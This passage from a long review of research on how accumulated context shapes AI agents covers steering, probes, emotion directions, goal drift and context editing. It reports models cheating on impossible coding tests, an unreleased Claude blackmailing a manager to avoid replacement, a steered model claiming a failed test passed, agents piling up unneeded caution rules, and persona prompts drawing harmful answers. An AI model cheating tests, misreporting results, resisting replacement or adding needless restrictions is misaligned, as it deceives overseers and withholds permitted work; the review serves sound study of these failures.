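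A language model scored the code, and it agreed with a person about whether the code was vulnerable in 91% of a sample of 85 replies. That sample is too small to show whether the language model judged code more harshly when the code mentioned Tibet. CrowdStrike sells security products. No independent team seems to have published a replication, although anyone can download the model it tested and CrowdStrike lists most of the wording it used.

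## Measurements inside the model

Researchers could predict Gemma's misbehaviour after rejection from readings of its internal states, but not from the tone of its replies. Such readings are useful because different processes can produce the same text. If the agent in the billing project edits the resend function a third time, we can't tell from the edit alone whether copying or inference produced it. Measurements inside the model might tell us, or at least show which parts of the context the edit depended on.

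### Probes and steering

A model processes each token in a series of layers, often several dozen. After each layer it has a list of several thousand numbers for the token, called activations. Researchers treat this list as a point in a space, and many concepts seem to correspond to directions in that space. To find a direction for politeness, for example, they could run a model on polite text and on rude text, then subtract one average from the other:

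$$v = \text{mean}(h \mid \text{polite}) - \text{mean}(h \mid \text{rude})$$

Here $h$ stands for the activations at a chosen layer. A probe measures how far the activations for some new text point in this direction. (Some probes are instead classifiers trained on labelled examples.) Steering adds the direction to the activations while the model runs, or subtracts it:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha \,\lVert h \rVert\, v$$

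With $v$ scaled to length 1 and $\alpha = 0.25$, the added part is a quarter as long as the activations themselves.

A probe reading that rises before a model cheats may be only a symptom of what causes the cheating. If steering the model along a direction changes how often it cheats, that direction has some causal effect. Researchers can also disable one part of a model and see what the model can no longer do. They learned much of what they know about copying this way.

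### Induction heads

Each layer contains many attention heads, and each head moves information from some earlier tokens to the current one. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, described how two heads in different layers can work together to repeat a sequence. Take the text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", and treat each word as one token:

1. At "sat", the first head attends to the token just before it and records in the activations for "sat" that "cat" came before. It does the same at every other token.
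2. At the second "cat", the second head searches the earlier text for a token that came after "cat", and finds "sat".
3. The second head copies "sat" forward, which makes it more likely as the next token. Once "sat" is in the text, the same steps favour "on", and so on through the sentence.

The second head is the induction head. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that the process takes two layers because the activations for "sat" initially contain no information about "cat", so the later head would have nothing to match.

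The process works even on a repeated string of random tokens, so it doesn't depend on what the text means or who wrote it. Olsson and colleagues suggested that a looser version, which matches similar tokens as well as identical ones, might account for most in-context learning. They had strong causal evidence for this in small attention-only models, but mainly correlational evidence in large ones.

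Later work gives induction heads a narrower role, though they clearly matter for repetitive patterns. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when all the induction heads were disabled in models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, the models' predictions of artificial token sequences fell to chance. Disabling the same number of other heads made little difference.

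According to *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025), learning a task from examples depends more on function-vector heads than on induction heads. Function-vector heads carry a compact summary of the task, and adding that summary when the prompt has no examples can make the model do the task. In 12 models of up to 7 billion parameters, disabling these heads substantially lowered accuracy on prompts with ten examples. In the models above 1 billion parameters, disabling induction heads lowered accuracy little more than disabling random heads, as long as Yin and Steinhardt left on the heads that were of both kinds.

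Earlier studies had mostly measured something else, namely how much easier the 500th token of a text is to predict than the 50th. Induction heads do matter for that. The two findings are compatible, then, and together they suggest that a model has separate machinery for repeating text and for representing what task the text shows. (The separation isn't complete, since many function-vector heads start out as induction heads early in training.)

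Copying also contributes to the damage from wrong answers in the context. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) compared models given correct and incorrect examples. The models' provisional answers were much the same in the early layers, but after a certain layer the incorrect examples lowered accuracy. Some attention heads in late layers were copying the false answers, and disabling them reduced the harm. Removing such heads permanently could be a mistake, because according to *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) they also help with useful tasks that follow an unusual rule, such as ciphers and addition in base 8.

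#### Copying the nearest example

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, designed a test in which copying an example and applying a rule give different answers. The prompt defines four endings for made-up words: "small" adds -il, "big" adds -or, "one" adds -um and "many" adds -nak. It then shows three of the four combinations, including "big one zud = zud-or-um", and the model must complete "big many wug". The definitions give wug-or-nak, but a model that copies the ending of the nearest example will rank wug-or-um higher.

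Of 17 models, six clearly preferred the copied answer, eight clearly preferred the correct one, and three were in between. Size didn't determine which answer a model preferred, since Pythia-12B copied while Qwen3-1.7B followed the rule. Yang and colleagues also blocked the models' attention to single parts of the prompt. In the Pythia models that copied, blocking the ending of the nearest example had about twice as much effect as blocking the word "many". In the models that followed the rule, the word "many" mattered several times more than the example. This kind of evidence nearly answers the question about the billing agent, because it shows which text controls the output.

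A small model was also trained with a penalty on the ten attention heads that most favoured copying, until those heads almost ignored the nearest ending. The model still never produced the correct form. So copying had not been masking an ability to apply the rule, which the model would have had to learn separately.

### Directions for character

Directions can also represent traits such as sycophancy, the habit of flattering or agreeing with the user. Chen and colleagues introduced these directions, called persona vectors, in 2025. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that their method needs only a plain-language description of the trait and computes the vector as the difference between average activations with and without the trait. Developers can use the vectors to monitor a model's character or to steer it without retraining.

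Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) extended this from single traits to whole characters in *The Assistant Axis*. They had three open-weight models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, and computed the average activations for each role. The Assistant Axis is the average activations for the models' normal replies minus the average for the roles. It closely matches the main way the characters differ, with reviewers and consultants at one end and bards and ghosts at the other.

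The axis partly predates post-training. When Lu and colleagues steered base models towards the Assistant end, the models more often described themselves as therapists or consultants and less often mentioned a religious purpose. This fits the persona selection model, in which post-training refines a character the base model could already play.

#### Conversations that move the model

Lu and colleagues had other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, 100 on each of four subjects. All three models drifted slightly in coding and writing conversations but stayed in the Assistant's normal range. They drifted much further in conversations that resembled therapy and in philosophical ones about AI. Requests for checklists, edits or technical explanations kept the models near the Assistant end, while emotional disclosures and demands that the model describe its inner experience pushed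 them away.

The user's latest message predicted 53 to 77% of the variation in the model's position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since its previous reply. Lu and colleagues take this to mean that the latest message matters more than the model's previous position. That may be right, but the latest message also reflects the conversation's topic, such as code or grief, so it would predict the position even if the whole history mattered.

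In one case, a user told Qwen to play a broker of inside information and then asked it a series of ordinary how-to questions. Its position gradually returned to normal. It then refused to help with a fake passport in half of the runs, although it had consistently answered earlier unethical requests. It seems that ordinary tasks can return the model to its Assistant persona even while the role-play instruction is still in the context.

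Models were more likely to give harmful answers when they were farther from the Assistant. Lu and colleagues gave the models a role in one turn and a harmful question in the next. The models' position after the first turn correlated with the rate of harmful answers at between 0.39 and 0.52, which would account for roughly 15 to 27% of the variation. The role itself also made a difference, as the demon gave more harmful answers than the angel even though both were about equally far from the Assistant.

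To test whether the position had a causal effect, they set a minimum $\tau$ for the reading along the axis $v$:

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\; 0)$$

Here $\langle h, v\rangle$ is the reading. With a minimum of 5, a reading of 3 would rise to 5 and a reading of 7 would stay at 7. In Qwen and Llama, applying the minimum cut harmful replies to prompts that assign a dangerous persona by nearly 60%, without lowering overall scores on four tests of ability. In one simulated conversation without the minimum, Llama encouraged a distressed user who wanted to leave the world behind. With the minimum in place, it recognised the distress and suggested talking to other people.

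The axis is weak evidence about the billing session. Coding barely moved the models along it, and Lu and colleagues didn't compare coding sessions that went well with ones that went badly. A careless programmer might be as close to the Assistant end as a careful one, since the axis mainly separates assistants from dramatic characters. The models were also not reasoning models (Qwen ran with thinking off), so current agents could behave differently.

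### Desperation and cheating on tests

Repeated failure has a clearer effect on another set of directions. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, studied 171 emotion words in Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each word, the model wrote 1,200 short stories about a character who felt that emotion. To get a direction for each emotion, the researchers averaged the activations over its stories and subtracted the average over all the emotions.

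The resulting directions respond to meaning as well as to emotional words. When a user reported taking a painkiller, the "afraid" reading rose as the dose went from safe to dangerous, although only the number in the message changed. In one test, the "loving" reading rose at the start of the reply to every message, including a complaint that the model's last answer was useless, so the model does not simply mirror the user. This is one more reason to doubt that an angry user makes the model angry.

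*Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the work, describes a coding task in which Claude had to add up a list of numbers within a time limit that no legitimate solution could meet. Claude's first solution was correct but too slow. The model's internal "desperate" reading started low, rose after each failure and peaked as Claude considered cheating. Claude then noticed that all the test lists shared a mathematical property and wrote a shortcut that worked only for such lists. The reading fell once the shortcut passed.

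In a set of similar tasks, steering Claude's activations towards "desperate" made it cheat more often, and steering them towards "calm" made it cheat less often. Because the researchers changed the activations, these results don't show how often Claude cheats in ordinary use. The same applies to a test in which Claude could blackmail a manager to avoid being replaced. An early, unreleased version blackmailed the manager in 22% of runs without steering, and more often when steered towards "desperate". Anthropic reports that the released model rarely does this.

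Claude's tone did not reliably reflect its internal state. Subtracting the "calm" vector increased cheating and produced outbursts in capital letters. Adding the "desperate" vector increased cheating just as much, but the text sometimes read as composed and methodical.

The reading also rises without any steering. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026), a later model, describes a session in which a broken tool returned nothing 847 times in a row. The "frustrated" reading peaked during the first dozen or so failures, and the "desperate" reading rose gradually. In some other sessions, such readings rose before the model cheated.

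Sofroniew and colleagues found no sign of a lasting mood stored separately from the text. The readings follow whichever emotion is relevant to the passage the model is processing, though the model can still use earlier passages. This fits with Gemma's distress almost vanishing when the user asked about a refrigerator. Hong (2026) repeated the first part of the work on the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Nine of eleven checks passed, but steering behaved differently.

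#### A direction for "this task is going badly"

*Breaking Bad* (Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) gives exact rates for a similar experiment on open-weight models. The researchers built a direction they call task badness from stories in which everyday jobs, such as tuning a piano, went well or badly. None of the stories involved cheating, and the instructions ruled out emotional words.

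The models first saw a failed test and a sentence giving the number of failures so far and the running time in seconds. The reading rose with the number of failures, levelling off at around ten, but didn't rise with the running time. Qwen3.6-27B then received a coding task with contradictory tests, where the honest response was to report the contradiction. Over the ten turns before the model cheated, the reading rose from about 3.8% to 6.1% of the length of the activations, and after it cheated, the reading fell to 0.8%. In runs where the model didn't cheat, the reading hardly rose but stayed high to the end.

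The rise gives only a rough warning of cheating. If we pick one cheating run and one honest run at random, the cheating run has the larger rise about 77% of the time. Of the honest runs, 73% at some point reached the level at which other runs cheated.

On one task Qwen cheated in 97% of runs. The table shows what happened when the researchers subtracted different directions, all at a strength of 0.25:

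| Direction subtracted | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| None | 97% |
| Nostalgia | 83% |
| Task is impossible | 80% |
| Task is hard but progressing | 77% |
| Desperation | 64% |
| Task is going badly | 39% |

Adding a random direction made no difference. On a second task, Qwen cheated in 41% of runs, and adding the task badness direction at a strength of 0.25 raised the rate to 87%.

At these strengths, Qwen always identified the tests as impossible to satisfy, but steering changed how long it tried honest fixes before cheating. So the direction does more than carry the information that the tests can't pass, which Gemma might reasonably have inferred from seven rejections.

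The results were less clear in the other two models. In GPT-OSS-20B, the reading was high in failing runs whether or not the model cheated. Subtracting the direction lowered cheating from 18.7% to 4.0%, but adding it had no clear effect. In Gemma-4-31B, adding the direction raised cheating on the contradictory tests and subtracting it lowered cheating, but neither had an effect on a business task with unclear rules about what counted as cheating.

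### What a direction stands for

A probe may detect something other than the concept it was trained to detect. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained a probe on Gemma 3 27B to tell factual answers from false ones. They made sure it still worked when a prompt told the model to give the opposite of the correct answer to every question. Then they replayed a conversation about spiritual energy in which the assistant came to describe itself as a god. The probe then rated false answers to questions on that subject as more factual than true ones. The model's accuracy on those questions fell from 77.8% to 0%, while its accuracy on basic science fell only from 99% to 95%.

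Gemma hadn't written the conversation, so the change didn't depend on the model reaching these views itself. In a scripted argument between two AIs about whether they were conscious, the probe's reading shifted back and forth as the speakers alternated. Lampinen and colleagues conclude that the model was playing a role rather than changing its beliefs. A lie detector based on this probe would fail in the conversations where it was most needed.

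Science fiction stories changed the reading much less than the conversations did, even a story in which an AI with the model's name became conscious. This is consistent with the model using a label such as "story" as evidence about how to interpret a text. But the stories and conversations also differed in content and form, so the label may not explain the whole difference.

Peiris (2026) argues in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* that emotion directions may track situations instead of emotions. People describe trapped characters with desperate words, so a direction built from stories about desperation will also respond when a model is running out of options. On this view, the "desperate" reading falls after a successful cheat because the model now has a way out, and neither the reading nor any emotion need have caused the cheating. Peiris also points out that in tests of destructive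 actions on Mythos Preview, positive emotions made such actions more common and negative emotions made them rarer, which is hard to explain if negative emotion drives misbehaviour.

Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues provide some evidence against this. They split task badness into a part that lies along 53 emotion directions and a remainder. Subtracting the emotional part lowered cheating from 97% to 33%, while subtracting the remainder at equal strength lowered it only to 70%. However, emotion directions built from stories may also contain information about situations, so the split can't fully answer Peiris. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) questions whether any of this should be called "emotion", objecting that Claude's representations alter its output without reorganising attention, decision speed and motivation as human emotions do.

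Steering can also put a model into states that no real text would produce. When Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues subtracted task badness at a strength of 0.5, Qwen stopped cheating completely, but in 13 of 20 runs it also wrote that a test had passed just after its context showed that the test had failed. It still solved the normal version of the task every time, so a simple test of ability would not have revealed the problem. Lampinen and colleagues also found that the same steering had opposite effects at different points in a conversation.

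Even the moderate steering strengths were about ten times as large as the natural rise before Qwen cheated. On the second task, a strength of 0.125 raised cheating by 34 percentage points. If the effect is proportional to strength, the natural rise of 2.3% would add only about 6 points. The true figure could be higher, because the researchers steered a single layer and a real context affects all of them.

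Changing the text and then reading the activations avoids this problem, as in the test that varied the number of failures. The same method could help with the billing session, by changing the log to attribute the two failed fixes to a colleague. If the reading still rose as much, it would reflect the state of the task rather than the model's representation of its own competence.

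## Records of long agent sessions

The experiments so far mostly used short tasks, and newer models have overtaken nearly all of those tested. Records of long sessions come from work closer to what agents now do, such as proving a theorem over several days or extending the same program eight times. But researchers control much less of what enters the context in these sessions.

### How long agents can work

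METR, a research group in Berkeley, rates tasks by how long they would take a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4 (released in March 2023), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, from Faster, Please!, put Claude Mythos Preview at roughly 16 hours in May 2026.

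These figures are very uncertain. METR's interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the test set. METR (2026) had already noted in January that the set contained relatively few tasks the latest models couldn't do, so the stronger models released since will be even harder to measure. The evidence for those models is mostly demonstrations. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* describes a November 2026 demonstration in which Claude Fable 5.2 coordinated more than 1,000 subagents for eight days and produced an operating system that boots on a laptop. Anthropic chose to publicise that run, so it doesn't show how often such a project succeeds.

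Most people wouldn't call a 50% success rate reliable, either. If failures occur at a constant rate, as in the formula for the running-total task, a 16-hour horizon at 50% success corresponds to about 5 hours at 80% and 14 minutes at 99%.

GPT-5 was among the strongest models in the experiments with planted errors, and its horizon was about a fifth of Mythos Preview's. The effects may therefore be smaller in current agents than in those experiments. But an error has much more time to spread in a session that lasts for days.

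### Dividing a proof among many contexts

In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Over 11 days, dozens of Claude agents wrote it in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. They produced about six billion output tokens, 6,000 times what a million-token context window can hold.

The first attempts failed. The agents had some early success, then lost track of the state of the project and stopped collaborating effectively. The effort succeeded after a switch to Prove2Me, a platform from Columbia University. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia lab behind it, describes its main idea as a single tree of mathematical statements linked by Lean proofs. Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, explains how the agents used it:

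1. An agent asks the platform which unproved statements are ready to work on.
2. It either proves one of them or splits it into smaller statements, which other agents can take.
3. Each statement and its proof have a separate file that compiles independently, so many agents can work at once.

An agent could therefore build on an earlier result by reading only its statement, not its proof or any failed attempts. The team proved 30,300 theorems this way, using about 200,000 output tokens per theorem. The final proof uses 29,500 of these theorems.

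Lean also prevents agents from marking false theorems as proved in the shared record, so later agents can rely on the list of proved theorems without knowing who added to it. Agents can still write mistaken notes. Lean doesn't check whether a statement means what its author intended, but for the final theorem, a separate program confirmed that the statement matched the one in Lean's main library. Even failed attempts were useful after Lean's check, supplying about 7% of the final proof's lines, excluding boilerplate.

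It's unclear how much the division into small contexts contributed to Prove2Me's results. Prove2Me also made Lean faster to run and let agents search for existing theorems by description, and a researcher occasionally told the agents what to prioritise.

Martin and co-workers later repeated the proof without Prove2Me or a researcher directing the work. One lead agent and 999 helpers, each running an early version of Fable 5.2 in its own sandbox, used an ordinary database to claim tasks, share notes and log finished work. They took 28.7 hours and used a third as many output tokens as the first run. This suggests that the agents didn't need a specialised platform but did need some shared record outside their own windows. The comparison is loose, because these agents had a list of 60 statements to prove and 47 lemmas from the first proof.

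### False beliefs in an agent's notes

Most projects have no tool like Lean to check what agents write down. Google's technical report on Gemini 2.5 (2025) describes Gemini 2.5 Pro playing Pokémon Blue, a game that takes an agent hundreds of hours. The harness supplied summaries of earlier play and a list of goals so that the agent could continue.

At one point in the game, a thirsty guard blocks the road until the player gives him a drink from a vending machine. In a later remake, the guard wants tea, an item that doesn't exist in the original. Gemini played as if it needed the tea and spent many hours looking for it. The report uses the term "context poisoning" for the worst cases of this kind, in which false information about the game gets into both the goals and the summaries and can take a very long time to undo.

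The game did little to correct the mistake. A player who searches a building and finds no tea has learned only that the tea isn't in that building. The old tests in the billing project also do little to correct a mistake, because they still pass.

The notes may not be the only cause, however. The idea of the tea presumably came from what Gemini had learned in training about the remake, so it could have returned even if someone had erased the notes. To test this, one could delete every mention of tea, restart from the same point in the game and see whether the agent starts looking for it again.

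The report also notes that when the context grew well beyond 100,000 tokens, the agent tended to repeat actions from its history instead of making new plans. This looks like the copying in the controlled experiments, but the agent also gets stuck in harder places as the game goes on, and any player might repeat actions there.

A comparable problem from 2026 involves caution instead of false facts. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* has a section called "Keep caution from piling up", about agents that ask for approvals they don't need or hold back routine work. Among other changes, it recommends removing lines from the notes and rules that agents carry. Such lines might accumulate when, for example, an agent deletes the wrong file and notes that it should ask before deleting anything. Agents in later sessions would then read the note as a standing rule. Each note is sensible when the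 agent writes it, but nothing prompts anyone to remove it. A vendor's guide is weaker evidence than a published log, though it suggests that the problem is common enough to need advice.

### Code that gets worse with each extension

An agent's own code can also carry its earlier decisions forward, even if it keeps no notes. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 36 programming problems, each divided into three to eight checkpoints. In one problem, the agent first writes a tool that searches Python files, and later checkpoints add other languages and more complicated searches. The agent must extend its earlier code, but each checkpoint starts without the earlier conversation, so only the files carry over.

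They measured two kinds of decline. Verbosity is the share of lines that duplicate other code or match one of 137 wasteful patterns. Structural erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in functions that are already complicated. To calculate it, they first give each function $f$ a mass:

$$\text{mass}(f) = CC(f) \times \sqrt{SLOC(f)}$$

Here $SLOC$ is the number of lines of code and $CC$ is the cyclomatic complexity, which is roughly the number of branches plus one. Erosion is then the share of the total mass in functions with a complexity above 10:

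$$\text{Erosion} = \frac{\sum_{CC(f) > 10} \text{mass}(f)}{\sum_{f} \text{mass}(f)}$$

Suppose a program has one large function with 100 lines and a complexity of 12, and ten small ones with 16 lines and a complexity of 3 each. The large function has a mass of 120, and the small ones have a combined mass of 120, so erosion is 50%. If the agent implements a feature by adding 44 lines and eight branches to the large function, erosion rises to 67%. Spreading the same lines and branches over four new functions would lower erosion to 43%.

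Erosion rose in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7's main function grew from 38 to 240 lines over eight checkpoints, and its complexity rose from 13 to 92. By the end, the function handled seven options with seven nearly identical pairs of branches and no shared helper.

Average erosion was also higher in agent code (0.68) than in code from 473 public Python projects (0.34). In agent code, it grew by 0.026 per checkpoint, about five times the median rate between sampled commits in the human projects. This comparison of growth rates is shaky because a checkpoint always adds a substantial feature, while a sampled commit may change very little.

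#### Whether better prompts slow the decline

Orlanski and colleagues tried two other prompts with three of the models. One listed bad habits to avoid, and the other required a written plan before any code. The table gives average erosion, followed by the percentage of checkpoints at which the program passed every test:

| Model | Plain prompt | Habits to avoid | Plan first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 0.64 / 11.2% | 0.42 / 11.2% | 0.55 / 8.2% |
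| GPT-5.4 | 0.51 / 10.7% | 0.28 / 9.2% | 0.39 / 9.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49 / 14.8% | 0.21 / 9.2% | 0.29 / 8.2% |

Both prompts produced cleaner code from the start, but the code still got worse at about the same rate, an average of 1.3 percentage points per checkpoint. Only GPT-5.4 with the list of habits produced better code at the last checkpoint than at the first. The cleaner code didn't pass more tests, and GPT-5.5's code passed noticeably fewer.

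It isn't clear how much the erosion matters in practice. It had almost no correlation with whether the next checkpoint passed its tests (−0.018) and only a weak one with that checkpoint's cost (0.167). The number of lines predicted both better. Erosion may matter more over years of maintenance than over eight checkpoints, but the benchmark can't test that.

The decline happened without any conversation history, which matters for the billing agent. Starting a new session removes the failed attempts from its context window, but the agent will read their results again as soon as it opens the files.

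The cause is harder to identify. The agent may be continuing the pattern in the existing code, or adding a branch may be easier than reorganising the program. Mohammadi and colleagues found that agents followed a good example in existing code only a third of the time, which is weak evidence against pure copying. To separate the explanations, researchers could replace the agent's code halfway through with a well-organised program that does the same thing. If the next extension were equally tangled, the old code would not be the cause.

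### Drifting away from a goal

An agent may also stop pursuing its assigned goal. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, studied this in a simulated investment fund. The system message told the agent to pursue profit at first, as a means to minimising the emissions of the companies in its portfolio. Once the fund reached a target size, the agent had to switch to minimising emissions on its own. In the hardest version, clients then sent emails arguing that it should keep pursuing profit.

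All four models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini) drifted at least slightly from the original goal, and they drifted further after a longer profit phase. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best. It never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs and lapsed only by failing to sell some it already held.

Arike and colleagues then changed the history to find out why:

- They replaced the profit phase with one repeated token, keeping the length the same. Drift mostly fell well below its earlier level, so the distance from the system message wasn't the main cause.
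- They kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's replies, tool calls and tool results with nonsense. Drift rose with the number of nonsense replies.
- They swapped histories. GPT-4o mini drifted less when it continued Claude's profit phase, and Claude bought the wrong stocks for the first time when it continued GPT-4o mini's.

They conclude that pattern-matching is the main cause of drift, but call the evidence from the nonsense test only suggestive. That caution seems right, because an agent that copies nonsense can't call its tools, and the score counts this as complete drift even though the agent hasn't adopted a different goal. Most of the individual differences after the swap also weren't statistically significant.

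#### Inheriting another agent's history

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the work with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They measured drift at each step $t$ from what the fund held:

$$GD_t = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{R_t - W_t}{T_t}\right)$$

Here $R_t$ is the money in stocks that suit the goal, $W_t$ is the money in the wrong stocks and $T_t$ is the total budget. When all the money is in stocks, drift is the share in the wrong ones. When the goal was profit and the emails contained arguments for the environment, the newer models showed essentially no drift over 30 steps. When these models took over from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted for 30 steps, Qwen3-235B and the standard Gemini 2.5 Flash kept drifting. The thinking versions of Gemini and Claude usually identified the right goal but had trouble returning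 to it fully. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to it fully.

So a model that behaves well from a clean start may behave badly when it inherits a bad history. But some of this may not be drift. The models inherited a portfolio as well as a transcript, and had to sell the old stocks to reach a score of zero. In a related test, they put new money into the right stocks but left the old holdings alone. GPT-5-mini did something similar, but only when the system message didn't say that the budget included existing holdings. That looks more like the result of an unclear instruction than of a changed goal. All the models in the 30-step test also continued the same GPT-4o-mini run, so another bad history might have affected them differently.

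Another experiment avoids the problem of a weaker predecessor by using the model's own history. Menon and colleagues had a model pursue profit for 15 steps, then changed the goal in its system message to cutting emissions and left the rest of the history in place. The GPT and Gemini models switched to the new goal at once, as did Claude Sonnet 4.5 with thinking. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without thinking consistently failed to switch, so for these two the 15 steps of history outweighed the system message, which has the highest rank in the context.

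How consistently a model put the system message above user messages didn't predict how well it resisted drift. The Gemini models followed the user when a user message directly contradicted the system message, yet they had switched reliably after the edit. Qwen3-235B mostly obeyed the system message in a direct conflict but followed the history after the edit. Commands and patterns in the context therefore seem to be partly separate influences.

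Recovery also depends on the setting. In a simulated emergency room, where the agent had to put insured patients first, most models recovered fully from a bad inherited history. Menon and colleagues suggest that this is mainly because the choice there is simpler. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) tests coding agents with code comments that argue against an instruction. Violations tended to increase as the session went on, but they were much more common when the instruction went against security or privacy than when it protected them. A purely mechanical pull from the context should be equally strong in both directions, so the models' trained values must also affect which way they drift. The paper notes that its causal analysis is limited.

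### Replaying an edited transcript

Ordinary records can show that a problem occurs in real work, how long it lasts and what harm it does. But the history, the task and the notes all change together as a session goes on, so the records can't show which of them caused the problem. Researchers can test whether one item is the cause by editing it and leaving the rest of the context the same, as with the system message. They can make such edits to real transcripts too.

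In a replay, they take the log of a session, cut it just before the decision they care about, change one item and let the model continue. With the billing session, they could stop before the third attempt and correct the line about tests/unit in one version, while leaving it alone in another. Because a model's output varies, they would run each version many times and compare how often it edits the resend function:

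$$\text{effect} = p(\text{edit} \mid \text{changed context}) - p(\text{edit} \mid \text{original context})$$

If the agent edits the function about half the time, 100 runs of each version give a margin of error of about 14 percentage points on the difference between their edit rates, so a real effect of 10 points could easily go unnoticed.

The changed item can also be a statement about the situation. If an agent takes harmful actions during a security test, one possible explanation is that it thinks everything in the test is made up. To test this, researchers could rerun the scenario and tell the agent that the target is real. If the harmful actions became rarer, that explanation would be more likely.

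If they didn't, at least two possibilities would remain. The agent might not have believed the statement, since a fictional test could contain the same sentence. Or it might have believed it and carried on anyway, like the models that recognised a change in a user's life when asked but didn't account for it when planning.

A replay also keeps everything the original model wrote before the cut. If researchers change an early fact but leave later replies that assume the old one, the edited log contradicts itself, and the model may respond to the contradiction instead of the new fact. Removing those replies avoids the contradiction but changes more than the one fact.

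With the newest models, outside researchers may also have trouble changing earlier messages in a session. According to Anthropic's guide, the interface to Fable 5.2 can reject a request that includes the model's earlier thinking after the researcher changes a previous message. Researchers can put the new information in the latest turn instead, but that tests how the model responds to a correction rather than to a different history. They could presumably leave out the thinking, but the model would then continue without the reasoning that led to its earlier actions.

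## Tests of remedies: editing the context and training the model

The user with the duplicate invoices can try to get a better third attempt by deleting, shortening or rewriting parts of the context. A developer can also train the model so that a bad context does less harm. Researchers have tested both approaches, but mostly on exam questions and benchmark tasks rather than on a bug that remains after two attempted repairs.

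### Starting again with one complete request

The simplest edit is to open a new session and put every requirement into one message. Laban and colleagues recommend this, and it fits their finding that models did much better when the whole request came in one message. But the researchers already had a complete list of the requirements. A real user has to collect them from a long conversation, or ask the model to do it, and any that are missed will be absent from the new session.

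Repeating everything at the end of the old session helped GPT-4o less than a fresh start, probably because its earlier replies were still in the context. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation on five models, including the newer GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*. They took finished conversations in which a user had revealed a request piece by piece, replaced each of the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model write its last reply again. Over 2,973 conversations, scores rose by an average of 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a smaller set of 264, the gain was 0.069 with the single word and 0.068 when they repeated it to match the length of the original reply. Since shortening the replies made almost no difference, their content must have lowered the scores.

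An average gain of under 3 points is small. One likely reason is that the edit left the requirements scattered over several messages. Earlier replies can also contain correct partial work, and removing it would lower some scores.

Li and colleagues also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had produced worse results than the single-message version. At least one replacement improved the result in 63.7% of the conversations, although most replacements changed nothing. That percentage probably overstates the benefit, because each conversation got about six tries and a model's output varies a little even at the lowest temperature, so some bad results would have improved by chance. A fairer comparison would rerun the same conversations just as many times without edits. Starting fresh is also more practical, since a user can't tell in advance which reply to remove.

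### Dropping the oldest turns

A harness can instead keep only the last few turns. Sinha and colleagues tried this sliding window on their running-total task with Gemma 3 12B, and the model stayed accurate for longer with smaller windows. The task suits a window unusually well, because the model needs only the previous total, the new word and the list of values to find the next total.

Even with the window, if the previous total is wrong, the words needed to recalculate it may already be gone, and the error will carry over into every later total. Asking the models to recheck their work was no better. Gemma 3 models that recalculated the whole sum at every turn did better at first, but they filled their context sooner and their performance then collapsed. Qwen3 models with thinking enabled hardly improved, and sometimes made new arithmetic errors while checking.

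In a coding session, the oldest message usually contains the task and its limits. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, tested a window that kept only the last five turns. They used conversations of about 100,000 tokens whose first user message contained a lasting instruction, such as not to delete anything without approval. The window lost nearly all of these instructions. On real coding logs it kept 17.5% of them, partly because agents sometimes restate an instruction while they work.

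### Rewriting and filtering failed drafts

Cheng and colleagues tested two ways to clean up a wrong draft before the model tries again. In one, the model first corrects the draft and then solves the problem with the corrected version in its prompt. The other, filtering, takes three steps:

1. The model sees only the problem and writes a plan, without any working or answer.
2. It sees the plan and the draft, and copies out only the steps that are correct and useful.
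3. It solves the problem with those steps in its prompt.

Neither method asks the model to check the draft in the last step, so the fair comparison is with an unedited draft and no instruction to check it. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on the AIME 2024 contest problems, followed by the GPQA science questions:

| Model | No draft | Wrong draft | Rewritten draft | Filtered draft |
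|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.3 / 58.2 | 57.5 / 38.2 | 80.0 / 46.9 | 63.8 / 54.9 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9 / 47.0 | 41.3 / 26.7 | 52.5 / 33.3 | 53.1 / 43.7 |
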